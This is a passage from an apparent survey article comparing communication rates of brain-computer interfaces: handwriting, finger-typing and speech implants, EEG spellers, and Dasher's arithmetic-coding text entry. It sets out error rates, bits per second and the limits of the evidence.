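4. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can then replace unlikely letter sequences with likely words. Willett and colleagues did this only afterwards, to simulate autocorrection.

Training the network was difficult because T5's hand was paralyzed, so its movements could not show when each letter began. The researchers knew which sentence T5 was trying to write, so they used the single-letter recordings as templates to find the most likely start of each letter. They then cut the recordings into letters, stretched or compressed these in time by up to 30% and joined them into artificial sentences. This gave the network far more training data than the 572 sentences T5 attempted, which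 were recorded over 7.3 hours.

T5 copied sentences that the network had not seen in training. His speed levelled off at 90 characters per minute, with 5.4% of them wrong. The averages over all five test days were:

| Version of the output | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to T5 in real time | 5.9% | 25.1% |
| Same output, with language model afterwards | 0.89% | 3.4% |
| New network using the whole sentence, with language model | 0.17% | 1.5% |

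The word error rate in the first row is so high because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. If each letter has a 5.9% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 26% chance of at least one mistake. The network in the last row needs the end of the sentence before it can decode the beginning, so the speed in that row is not a live speed.

Ninety characters per minute is 18 words per minute, or 1.5 bits/s on the text scale. The system had no backspace, and T5 kept writing when he saw an error. Correcting mistakes as a typist does would have slowed him to about 16 words per minute (1.3 bits/s). In two sessions, he answered open questions at 73.8 characters per minute (14.8 words per minute, or 1.2 bits/s before corrections). Of those characters, 8.5% were wrong, or 2.25% with the language model.

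On the selection scale, 90 characters per minute at this accuracy is about 6.6 bits/s, while T5 reached 3.7 to 4.2 bits/s with a cursor. Like the ITR, this figure is calculated as if the 31 characters were equally likely, although T5 was writing English sentences. The network may have learned some English letter patterns from its training sentences, so his rate with random letters might be lower.

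### Why letters are easier to tell apart than straight lines

Handwriting may be easier to decode than the straight movements that steer a cursor because letters produce more distinct neural activity. Willett and colleagues tested this by having T5 attempt 16 letters and 16 straight pen strokes in different directions. For each movement, they measured how much its neural activity differed from that of the most similar other movement in the set. This difference was 72% larger for letters, so a classifier confused them less often in simulations with added noise.

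The extra distance comes mainly from changes over time. A straight stroke produces much the same activity from start to finish, while the pen changes direction several times in a letter. Willett and colleagues estimated that letters had 1.24 times as many independent patterns of activity across electrodes as lines did, and 2.65 times as many across time.

An example with two time steps shows why this helps. Suppose neural activity can take any level between −1 and 1, and a decoder has to distinguish four movements. If each movement has one constant level, the best levels are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. Neighbours then differ by ⅔ in each step, a combined distance of 0.94. If the level can change between steps, the movements can be high-high, high-low, low-high and low-low, where high is 1 and low is −1. The nearest neighbours are then 2 apart, so it takes about twice as much noise to confuse them.

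Willett and colleagues think this is one reason for the higher speed, but probably not the only one. A cursor decoder has to produce a velocity every few milliseconds, and every error moves the cursor to the wrong place until the user corrects it. Making the cursor more sensitive speeds up typing until errors make the cursor uncontrollable. The handwriting decoder can wait for a complete letter and only has to choose among 31 known shapes. The researchers also designed an artificial alphabet that should be even easier to decode, because most Latin letters begin with either a downstroke or a counter-clockwise curl, which makes them harder to tell apart at the start.

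Nearly all of this evidence comes from one participant, T5. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication*, recorded another paralyzed person attempting to write complex characters and reconstructed recognisable pen paths. This supports the claim that handwriting signals survive paralysis, but the study reconstructed the shapes of characters, so it provides little evidence about writing speed.

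### Decoding finger movements on a keyboard

In March 2026 the BrainGate group, which also worked with T5, published a decoder for ten-finger typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 22 words (110 characters) a minute, or 1.8 bits/s on the text scale, with 1.6% of words wrong.

The user attempts to type on a standard QWERTY keyboard. The decoder distinguishes 30 movements, three for each finger, enough for the alphabet and a few more keys. A recurrent neural network estimates the probability of each character every 20 milliseconds, and the on-screen keyboard highlights the most likely one. A language model then turns these probabilities into a sentence and revises it as the user types.

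One of the two participants, T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, typed at 110 characters per minute. The other, T17, has ALS and cannot speak, and he typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The position of the electrodes may explain part of the difference. According to Jude and colleagues' published dataset, both men had six arrays of 64 electrodes. All of T18's were in the area that controls arm and hand movement, four on the left side of the brain and two on the right. T17 had only two arrays in that area, both on the left, and his other four were in areas used for decoding speech. Since each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, T17's left hand was probably harder to decode.

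T18 also got faster with practice, starting at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reaching 110 over about two months of sessions, as *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy was stable, so most of the gain came from T18 attempting the movements faster. An EEG flicker speller leaves less room for such learning, because the interface sets the pace.

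Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes the 1.6% word error rate as "on par with able-bodied typing accuracy". Dhakal's volunteers left 1.2% of characters wrong, which could mean that up to 6% of their words contained an error, so the description is fair. But the volunteers typed without a language model, whereas the 1.6% was measured after a model had corrected the text. Both figures measure errors in the finished text, so they are a poor guide to how accurately the implant reads individual key presses.

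The top speed also comes mainly from copying. The dataset contains over a thousand sentences that T18 copied from the screen and only 16 that he made up. If making up sentences slowed him as much as it slowed T5's handwriting, he would write about 18 words per minute.

Neuralink claims almost twice T18's speed with the same approach. Tesla North reports that participants reached 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements that the software mapped to a digital keyboard. That would be 3.3 bits/s on the text scale, slightly faster than the average phone typist. A higher speed than T18's is plausible because the company's implant has more electrodes and its participants can practise every day. But the report doesn't give the error rate, the number of participants or whether they were copying text. At 40 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong, a user would be slower than T18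 after correcting them.

| Interface | Person | Task | Words per minute | Text scale (bits/s) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Pandarinath and colleagues) | T5 | copying | 7.8 | 0.65 | user deleted those he noticed |
| Cursor (Pandarinath and colleagues) | T6 | own words | 4.9 | 0.41 | user deleted those she noticed |
| Handwriting (Willett and colleagues) | T5 | copying | 18 | 1.5 | 5.4% of characters |
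| Handwriting (Willett and colleagues) | T5 | own words | 14.8 | 1.2 | 8.5% of characters |
| Finger typing (Jude and colleagues) | T18 | mostly copying | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% of words |
| Finger typing (Neuralink, company claim) | not named | not stated | 40 | 3.3 | not stated |

### Surgery and changing signals

Each published record in the table comes from one person, and T5 holds two of them. T5 was also the best of the three cursor users in 2017, so the average patient would probably do worse. Two of the three had ALS, including T7, who had the lowest scores and began each movement attempt more than a tenth of a second later than T6. The researchers could not tell whether his disease was responsible.

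All of these people had brain surgery. BrainGate's arrays connect to the computer through sockets fixed to the head, and someone has to plug in the cables. T15's carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up his system, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours. Neuralink's implant is wireless, and the company says it can now insert the electrode threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, which makes the operation less invasive.

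Pandarinath and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of people with an injury high in the spinal cord said they would be likely to adopt a wireless implant, compared with 39% for an EEG cap with wires. The implant was hypothetical, and respondents might answer differently about one with a socket in the skull.

Not all implanted electrodes pick up usable signals. Hahn and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 years of recordings from BrainGate's first 14 participants. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes recorded spikes, and this share declined by only 7% during participants' time in the trials, which averaged 2.8 years and lasted up to 7.6. In 11 of 14 arrays, the signal remained good enough to decode movement throughout. Neuralink's second user had about 400 of 1,024 electrodes working (about 39%), and its first user had 10 to 15% working after some of the threads came loose.

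Even a good signal changes from day to day because the electrodes shift slightly and the brain changes, so a decoder becomes less accurate within days. In T7 the signal changed within minutes, and the cursor began to drift to one side. The software corrected for this by tracking the cursor's average drift over about 30 seconds and subtracting it.

The usual remedy is to retrain the decoder every day for as long as the user has the implant. T5 wrote 50 sentences before each handwriting test. Ten sentences took him 8.7 minutes, and at that pace all 50 took about 43 minutes, longer than the 36 minutes of calibration for the fastest user of the record EEG speller. Willett and colleagues later calculated that T5 would have got 8.5% of characters wrong after retraining on ten sentences, and that he needed 30 to match the 5.9% he achieved. T18 typed 20 to 60 sentences before his tests on most days.

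Software might eventually retrain decoders without the user noticing. Willett and colleagues simulated a decoder that retrained itself using the language model's corrected text as the true text. With a week or less between sessions, it got 7.3% of characters wrong, compared with 11.1% without retraining. T15 has come closest to using such a system in daily life. His speech decoder adjusts itself in the background, but his cursor decoder still needs a calibration of a few minutes or less each day. He kept this up at home for many months without a researcher present.

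## Implanted speech decoders

T15 steers his cursor with electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and he uses them mainly to talk. ALS has made his speech so unclear that only people who know it well can understand him. The system detects his attempts to speak and shows the words on a screen. In daily life he averages 56 words per minute, about two and a half times the top speed of the fastest published typing implant.

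### How attempted speech becomes text

To say a word, the motor cortex sends commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. These commands can still be read in people who can no longer speak clearly, as *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) showed with T12, a woman with ALS. She had two arrays of 64 electrodes in the motor area for speech and two more in Broca's area, which has long been linked with speaking. From one second of activity in the motor area, software could distinguish 33 movements of the face and mouth with 92% accuracy, and 50 words with 94%. With activity from Broca's area, accuracy was below 12%. The decoder therefore depends on T12's attempts to move her mouth, although news stories often describe such systems as turning thoughts into speech.

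Recognising whole words in this way would require recordings of every word in the vocabulary. Speech decoders avoid this by recognising phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words. American English has 39 phonemes, and "bat" consists of three. Software that can recognise the phonemes can decode words that the user never attempted during training.

T15's current system works as follows:

1. Every 20 milliseconds, the software counts the spikes on each of his 256 electrodes and measures the signal's power in the frequency range of spikes. This gives 512 numbers.
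2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest numbers into probabilities for the 39 phonemes, for silence and for a "blank", which means that no new phoneme has started.
3. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the phoneme probabilities and ordinary English. The best guess appears on the screen while T15 is still speaking.
4. When he stops, the software analyses the whole sentence again, and a larger language model chooses among the most likely versions.
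5. If T15 wants, a text-to-speech program reads the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness.

As with T5's handwriting, the training recordings don't show when each sound begins. Speech decoders use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which doesn't require this timing, so they don't need templates to find it. The method merges repeated outputs and then deletes the blanks, so "B, B, blank, A, T, T" and "B, blank, A, A, blank, T" both become "bat". Training raises the combined probability of all the output sequences that reduce to the right phonemes, wherever those phonemes fall in the recording.

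In simplified form, the language model scores each candidate word sequence W as

score(W) = log P(W | neural activity) + α log P(W)

The first term measures how well the phonemes of W fit the recording, the second measures how common W is in English, and α sets the weight of the second. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.7 and P a probability of 0.3, and the sentence so far is "she peeled a". If the language model rates "pear" 100 times as likely as "bear" as the next word, and α is 1, "pear" is favored by 30 to 0.7. The network most often confuses sounds that the mouth forms in similar ways, such as B and P, and the language model helps tell them apart.

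T12's results show how much the language model contributes. The network got 19.7% of her phonemes wrong. At that rate, 58% of four-phoneme words would contain at least one error, but only 24% of the words in the final text were wrong.

### Two systems from 2023

The first speech decoder for a paralyzed person appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. In August 2023, *Nature* published papers on two decoders with much larger vocabularies on the same day.

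T12 copied sentences from a collection of telephone conversations. Each day she began by attempting 260 to 480 sentences as training data, which took 41 minutes on average, and by the last day she had attempted 10,850. In the live tests she spoke at 62 words per minute, or 5.2 bits/s on the text scale. The word error rate (wrong, missing and inserted words divided by words intended) was 23.8% with the 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50. Mouthing the words silently tired her less, and the error rate with the large vocabulary was almost the same (24.7%).

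In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) used a sheet of 253 electrodes resting on the surface of the brain, over the areas that control the face and mouth. Each electrode picks up the activity of many neurons at once, as an EEG electrode does, but without the skull in between. The participant, a 47-year-old woman who had lost her speech to a stroke 18 years earlier, tried to say sentences without making a sound. The system decoded them at a median of 78 words per minute (6.5 bits/s), with a median word error rate of 25.5%. She reached 14 words per minute with the head-tracking device she normally used.

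Her decoder had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. When Metzger and colleagues later reanalysed the same recordings with a vocabulary of 39,378 words, the error rate rose only slightly, to 27.6%. But all the test sentences still came from the original 1,024 words, so the analysis shows that the decoder remained nearly as accurate with more wrong options, but not how well it would recognise rarer words.

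About 45% of her sentences were decoded perfectly, while others lost their meaning, as when "How is your cold" became "Your old". Metzger and colleagues also simulated decoding with a fixed list of 50 useful phrases, which gave 101 words per minute with about 5% errors. That speed is misleading when compared with text speeds, because choosing one of 50 equally likely phrases conveys 5.6 bits however many words the phrase contains.

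Her signal was stable over time. The researchers trained a program to recognise 26 code words and then stopped updating it. It averaged 96.8% accuracy over the next 19 sessions, which included a 61-day break. T12's decoder covered far more words and was more sensitive to time. Its error rate rose to 30% when it had no training data from the day of the test.

Willett and colleagues thought a 24% error rate was probably still too high for everyday use, and compared it with 4 to 5% for good speech-recognition software.

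### Fewer errors in 2024

In July 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in T15's speech motor cortex, giving him twice as many useful electrodes as T12 had. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) report in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* that after 30 minutes of training sentences on the first day, the error rate was 0.4% with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, it was 9.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session and was still 2.5% in the last five test sessions, more than eight months after the operation.

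This is the source of the widely quoted 97.5% accuracy. T15 spoke at 31.6 words per minute (2.6 bits/s) in those tests, half T12's speed but five times the 6.3 words per minute he managed with a head-controlled mouse.

The extra electrodes account for only part of the improvement. When Willett and colleagues varied the number of T12's electrodes in the analysis, each doubling cut the error rate by about 43%. A better language model also lowered her error rate from 23.8% to 17.4%. Doubling the electrodes and using the better language model would together bring it to about 10%, four times T15's rate. Card and colleagues suggest that T15's slow speech may have helped, since it gives the decoder more data for each sound. T15 may also have a clearer signal, but a comparison of two people can't show whether that explains the difference.

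T15 could still produce some sound, so his voice might have made the electrodes vibrate and revealed the words. The researchers looked for traces of these vibrations and found none.

T15 also used the decoder for conversations of his own. There was no script to compare with the output, so the researchers asked him what he had meant or worked it out from the context. They could do this for 925 of 1,189 sentences, in which 3.7% of words were wrong. Leaving out the other 264 could have biased the figure in either direction. In one session T15 confirmed what he had meant in all 43 of his sentences, and the error rate was 2.5%.

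### Nearly two years of use at home

For the first nine months, T15 could use the system only when a researcher was present, and he used it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. Then regulators allowed his carers to connect it themselves, and his use rose to 9.5 hours a day. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) describes what he did with it over the following year. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* identifies him as Casey Harrell, who was 47 by then and still working full time.

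The study covers 22.6 months after the operation, including the period before T15 could use the system independently. He was connected for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences with 1,960,163 words. At 56 words per minute, saying those words would take about 580 hours, or 15% of the time the system was on. The rest included listening, using the cursor on his computer and being idle.

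#### Accuracy in controlled tests

T15 did not reach the study's two best-known figures, 56 words per minute and more than 99% accuracy, at the same time. His accuracy exceeded 99% in copying tests in which he tried to speak aloud, at 30.6 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently in the same kind of test, he reached 49.7 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy.

His speed at home comes mostly from silent speech. He chose how to speak there, and at first he used his voice. As he moved to silent mouthing, which he found less effort, his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. The average of 56 words per minute is 4.7 bits/s on the text scale, or 2.8 to 6.1 bits/s across Shannon's range.

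#### Accuracy in daily life

T15 rated each sentence himself after seeing it on the screen. The instructions were strict, so a sentence with "cat" in place of "cats" did not count as correct.

| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he had edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The first three rows add up to the 92% in the study's summary. T15 said he counted a sentence as mostly correct if about two thirds of its words were right. The mostly correct group therefore includes sentences with one wrong word as well as "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Two thirds of his sentences ended up exactly as he intended, and a listener would probably have understood many of the others.

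These ratings also give a rough estimate of his word error rate. In the sentences he edited, he changed 12.7% of the words. If the "mostly correct" sentences had the same share of errors, and half the words in the "incorrect" ones were wrong, about 9% of all words were wrong when they first appeared. That is more than twice the 3.5% in the silent copying tests.

Card and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder was less consistent in conversation than in the tests. Accuracy varied with T15's fatigue, speaking rate, topic and sentence length. He often ran several sentences together, and a long utterance is less likely to be entirely right, although the longest error-free one had 215 words. His ratings are the only evidence of what he meant to say. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time, but they could not check this.

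Many incorrectly decoded sentences still read like good English, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which T15 rated "mostly correct". He could check the text before the computer read it aloud and edit it with his eyes or cursor. If a name was missing from the 125,000-word vocabulary, he could switch to a spelling mode and attempt to say its letters.

#### How the decoder stays accurate

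The ratings also keep the decoder up to date. When T15 marks a sentence as correct, the software treats it as a recording with a known text. It retrains on about two thirds of the day's new sentences, tests on the rest, and adopts a retrained version only if it does better in the test. T15 therefore needs few prompted sentences, and he can choose to do anywhere from none to 20 at the start of a day.

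After 600 days the researchers replaced the neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It reached 99.2% accuracy in copying tests with vocalised speech. Most of the home use came before that change, so the 92% mainly comes from the older, less accurate network.

### What companies announced in autumn 2026

Neuralink's VOICE trial is for people who have lost their speech. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the company announced on 28 October that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the trial, whose main purpose is to count complications in the first year after surgery.

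Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper on this result. The figures come from one person, and 凤凰网 reports that the company did not disclose what kind of test it used or how stable the performance was. If the participant was copying sentences, the result should be compared with T15's copying tests rather than the 56 words per minute he reached at home.

The error rate is believable for a first week, since T15 was above 95% accuracy after seven sessions with 6.6 hours of training data. The speed also has a precedent, since Metzger's participant reached 78 words per minute in 2023, though with a smaller vocabulary and four times the errors. Only the combination of that speed with so few errors is new. The 75 words per minute (6.3 bits/s on the text scale) is a little over half of Neuralink's target of 140 for the trial, according to Tesla North.

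Neuralink's method resembles the one at UC Davis. To calibrate the decoder for Kenneth Shock, the second participant, the company had him say sentences aloud, then mouth them, and finally only imagine saying them, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Until this autumn, users had to press a button to start and stop the decoder. In late October, Neuralink's engineers spent three days at a participant's home and built a version that detects when he tries to speak, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports. T15's system could already detect this in 2024. The engineers also connected the synthetic voice to phone calls and tested faster ways to correct errors. The next day, Musk predicted output faster than any human speech within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

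On 14 September, the Texas company Paradromics announced the first real-time conversations held through its implant. The participant, a woman in her sixties from Michigan, has a motor neuron disease, one of a group of illnesses that includes ALS. She received the implant in June. It records from individual neurons and sends the data wirelessly through the skin. She answered open questions and spoke with her grandchildren by phone, and the company quotes two of her replies that the system decoded without a mistake.

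This test is more realistic than copying because she chose her own words, but two perfect sentences are too few to estimate an error rate, and the company probably picked them because they were good. The evidence comes from a press release and has not been peer reviewed. It does show that a fully implanted device can decode sentences that the user composes, which matters because T15 depends on cables, sockets in his skull and a cart with four computers that he cannot take out of the house.

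### Speeds after corrections

The systems differ so much in accuracy that their raw speeds are hard to compare. The last column of the table adjusts the speeds as for the spellers, subtracting one correct word for each wrong one. For example, 62 words per minute with 23.8% errors becomes 62 × (1 − 2 × 0.238), or about 32 words per minute.

| System and task | Words per minute | Words wrong | Text scale (bits/s) | After corrections (words per minute) |
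|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023, copying | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 | 32 |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023, copying, 1,024 words | 78 | 25.5% | 6.5 | 38 |
| T15, 2024, copying | 32 | 2.5% | 2.6 | 30 |
| T15, 2026, copying aloud | 31 | under 1% | 2.6 | 30 |
| T15, 2026, copying silently | 50 | 3.5% | 4.1 | 46 |
| T15, 2026, daily life | 56 | about 9% (estimate) | 4.7 | 46 |
| Neuralink, 2026, company claim, task not stated | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 | 66 |

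By this measure, the 2024 system was no faster than the 2023 systems, but most of T15's sentences needed no correction. The rule also overstates the speed of inaccurate systems, because it assumes that users notice every error and can replace a word as quickly as they can say one. Selecting a wrong word by eye and choosing another takes longer.

T15's speed of 46 corrected words per minute is equivalent to 3.8 bits/s, more than twice the top speed of the typing implant. Neuralink's figure would be equivalent to 5.5 bits/s if it is confirmed.

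### What still limits the speed

#### The user's own speech

A speech decoder produces words as fast as the user attempts them. The fastest participant of 2023 had electrodes on the surface of the brain. T12, with half as many useful electrodes as T15, spoke twice as fast as T15 did in 2024. T15 then sped up by more than half when he stopped using his voice. These differences come mainly from the users, and both ALS and the strain of trying to speak slow people down.

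People might communicate faster by imagining speech than by attempting it, because imagined speech doesn't require them to move weak muscles. Paradromics reports that its participant's imagined and attempted speech produce distinct patterns of activity, and Neuralink used imagined speech in the last step of Shock's calibration. Neither company has published a speed comparison of the two.

Faster speech would also be harder to decode. At roughly four phonemes per word, the network has more than three of its 80-millisecond steps for each phoneme when T15 speaks at 56 words per minute. At a narrator's 160 words per minute, it would have just over one. The researchers could shorten the steps, but the network would still have fewer spikes from which to identify each phoneme.

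#### Delay

While T15 is speaking, the words appear with a delay of about 0.2 seconds. At the end of the sentence, the software analyses it again. With the transformer, this takes a median of 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones, and the language models account for nearly all of that time.

T15's sentences average 10.7 words, which take 11.5 seconds to say at 56 words per minute. If that speed counts only his speaking time, the extra 1.2 seconds lowers it to 51 words per minute, not including any time he spends rating or editing. The system also has to detect when he has finished, and the 2024 version waited for six seconds of silence unless he looked at a button on the screen. In a conversation, such pauses matter more than the lower average speed because other people start talking during them.

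Decoding sound directly removes most of the delay. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a system that turns brain activity recorded by 256 electrodes in a man with ALS into a voice he can hear as he speaks. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, puts the system's delay below 10 milliseconds and notes that it conveys his intended pace and intonation. But text decoders remove many of their errors by revising a word when the rest of the sentence makes another more likely, and a system that produces each sound immediately cannot do this.

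#### The number of electrodes

More electrodes mainly reduce errors. If each doubling of the electrode count kept multiplying the error rate by 0.57, going from 256 electrodes to 1,024 would lower T15's estimated error rate in daily life from 9% to about 3%. Willett and colleagues measured this trend with at most 128 electrodes and caution that it may not continue.

Even without errors, T15 would write only 56 words per minute, up from 46, unless he also spoke faster. Extra electrodes could also let him speak faster, because a clearer signal would keep errors tolerable at higher speeds.

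## All the channels on the same scales

The EEG record of 7.9 bits/s is for picking targets on cue, while T15's 46 corrected words per minute is for English that he meant to say. The two figures can't be converted directly into each other. EEG is ahead of the implants on some scales and far behind them on others.

### The comparison table

All rates are in bits/s, and the text rates are after corrections unless marked otherwise.

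| Channel | Year | Selection scale | Text scale | People and task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG flicker speller, record | 2026 | 7.9 | not measured | 10 healthy people, cued | peer-reviewed |
| EEG flicker speller, no cues | 2023 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 8 healthy people, one set phrase | peer-reviewed |
| EEG flicker speller, own words | 2019 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8 healthy beginners | peer-reviewed |
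| Cursor implant (T5) | 2017 | 3.7–4.2 | 0.65 | 1 paralyzed man, cued targets and copied text | peer-reviewed |
| Cursor implant (Neuralink) | 2026 | over 10 | not stated | personal best of one user | company claim |
| Handwriting implant (T5) | 2021 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1 paralyzed man, copying | peer-reviewed |
| Finger-typing implant (T18) | 2026 | not measured | 1.8 | 1 paralyzed man, mostly copying | peer-reviewed |
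| Finger-typing implant (Neuralink) | 2026 | not measured | 3.3 before corrections | not stated | company claim |
| Speech implant (T15) | 2026 | does not apply | 3.8 | 1 man with ALS, own words at home | peer-reviewed, error rate estimated |
| Speech implant (Neuralink) | 2026 | does not apply | 5.5 | 1 person with ALS, task not stated | company claim |
| Average typist | 2018 | under 21 | 4.3 | 168,960 volunteers, copying | peer-reviewed |
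| Fastest tenth of typists | 2018 | under 38 | 7.5 | the same volunteers | peer-reviewed |
| Speech, narrator's pace | – | does not apply | 13.3 | 160 words per minute | recommended pace |

The typists' selection rates are upper limits, because people type random characters much more slowly than English. Assuming 0.6 or 1.3 bits per character instead of one would change all the text rates but not the ratios between them.

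### How the scale changes the gap

On the selection scale, the EEG record is almost twice T5's best cursor average and about a fifth above his handwriting. Among brain interfaces, only Neuralink's unpublished figures are higher. The three cursor users that Pandarinath and colleagues tested averaged 2.4 bits/s, less than a third of the EEG average. But the ten EEG users were healthy, while the implant users were paralyzed.

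EEG falls behind on the text scale because each selected letter adds only about one bit. If the ten users of the record speller had found letters as quickly as they found cued targets, they would have written at 1.2 bits/s, slightly below T5's handwriting. The people tested by Shi and colleagues had to find the letters themselves and reached about 0.7 bits/s. T18's finger typing reaches 2.6 times that rate, and T15's speech decoder more than five times.

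The gap is widest when people write their own words. The beginners in the study by Renton and colleagues managed 0.3 bits/s, while T15 produces text about 13 times as fast at home. Ordinary speech is 3.5 times as fast as T15. At 46 words per minute, T15 is probably faster than a healthy person composing a message on a phone, since Foley's volunteers typed their own sentences on phones at 35. Foley's figure leaves out the time people spent working out what to say, and T15's probably does too.

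### How ideal coding would use the EEG record

If every selection conveyed only information that a reader could not have guessed, 7.9 bits/s would carry 7.9 characters a second at one bit per character, or about 95 words per minute. Shannon's range gives 73 to 158 words per minute. A speed of 95 would be twice T15's and slightly above the average for the fastest tenth of typists, but well below a narrator's.

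*Dasher* (MacKay, 2004) describes a text-entry system designed to make each selection count in this way. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, had the idea in 1997. The system runs arithmetic coding, a text-compression method, in reverse.

Arithmetic coding turns a text into a position on a line from 0 to 1:

1. A language model estimates how likely each letter is to come first. The line is cut into segments in alphabetical order, and each letter's segment is as long as its probability.
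2. The segment of the actual first letter is cut up in the same way, using the probabilities of the second letter given the first.
3. This continues to the end of the text, which then has a segment of its own.

The length of the final segment is the product of all the probabilities, and the number of bits needed to point to it is about

bits = −log₂ [p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …]

If the model gives "t" a probability of 0.16 as the first letter, "h" 0.4 after "t", and "e" 0.6 after "th", the segment for "the" has a length of 0.038, and pointing to it takes 4.7 bits. Picking the three letters one at a time from 40 targets takes 5.3 bits per letter, or 16 bits in total. Unlikely texts are still on the line, but their segments are shorter, so pointing to them takes more bits.

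A compression program stores the position and later works out the text from it. In a text-entry system, the user points to the position and the computer works out the text. A flicker speller could do this by dividing the current segment into 40 equal parts, one for each square. Each selection would then narrow the text down by the full 5.3 bits, however many letters that determines.

The 95 words per minute already accounts for errors, but reaching it would take an error-correcting code that spreads the message over many selections. A user who goes back to correct each mistake would instead get the achieved bit rate of about 7.6 bits/s, or 91 words per minute.

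### What people reached with Dasher

MacKay and David Ward built a program called Dasher on this idea. The letters appear in alphabetical order along one edge of the screen, in boxes sized by their probability. The user points at a box, the view zooms in on it, and boxes for the next letter appear inside. Pointing back towards the other side zooms out, which undoes mistakes. MacKay compares this to finding a book in a library that holds every possible book on one alphabetical shelf.

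Ward and MacKay (2002), in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, tested Dasher with an eye tracker, a camera system that follows where a person is looking. Two expert users and two novices took dictation from Jane Austen's *Emma* in five-minute sessions. After an hour of practice, they wrote at up to 25 words per minute. Using the same eye tracker with an on-screen keyboard that had word completion, the two experts reached only 15 words per minute and made about five times as many errors. An expert using Dasher with a mouse reached 34. GNOME's *Dasher Basics*, a help page for the program, gives later figures of 29 words per minute by eye and 39 by mouse.

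Eye tracking is a demanding benchmark for flicker spellers, because they too only detect where the user is looking, and an eye tracker does so without electrodes or flicker. Even with an on-screen keyboard, eye tracking reaches 15 words per minute, nearly twice the roughly 8 that Shi's participants would have reached after corrections. With Dasher, people steering continuously with their eyes wrote at only a quarter to a third of the 95 words per minute possible with ideal coding.

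Part of the shortfall comes from the language model, which looked only at the previous five characters. In the talk *Dasher*, Wallach says the program compresses most English to about 2 bits per character. A current model that needs about one bit could at most double the speed, and only if pointing limits users. Reading may limit them instead. The test also favoured Dasher because its model was trained on other passages of *Emma*.

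Good coding makes errors harder to notice. MacKay writes that Dasher makes it hard to misspell words. A user who steers into the wrong box is therefore likely to write a correctly spelled word that they did not intend, and has to read the text to catch it.

#### Dasher controlled by EEG

Felton, Lewis and colleagues (2007) connected Dasher to an EEG interface based on imagined movement. Five healthy people steered up and down or left and right by imagining movements of their hands or feet. Most had about 15 hours of training on the interface and two hours on Dasher. All five finished writing six short phrases, such as "turn tv on", but they took significantly longer than people using a mouse or the other input devices tested.

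Felton and colleagues set Dasher's speed to 0.21 bits/s for EEG after feedback from earlier users, compared with 1.0 bits/s for a beginner with a mouse. At one bit per character, 0.21 bits/s would allow 2.5 words per minute of ordinary English. Dasher's language model was trained on about 200 common phrases that included the six in the test, so the task was much easier than free writing. Users still found it hard to hold the cursor steady, because Dasher needs continuous control and their earlier training had required them to stay on a target for only half a second. Writing "head hurts" was difficult because there was an easier path to "headache". Four disabled participants did not control the cursor accurately enough to take part in the EEG test.

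Even efficient coding can get little text from an EEG signal that conveys 0.2 bits/s. The flicker speller has far more capacity, but its users make separate selections instead of steering, so Dasher's smooth zooming would not work with it directly.

### Word prediction in EEG spellers

EEG spellers have mostly used language models in a simpler way, by offering complete words next to the letters. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) describes a P300 speller with 40 keys, ten of which show words suggested by the language model GPT-3.5. The model completes the last word if it is unfinished and otherwise suggests the next one. Another key deletes a whole word, so undoing a wrong suggestion takes one selection.

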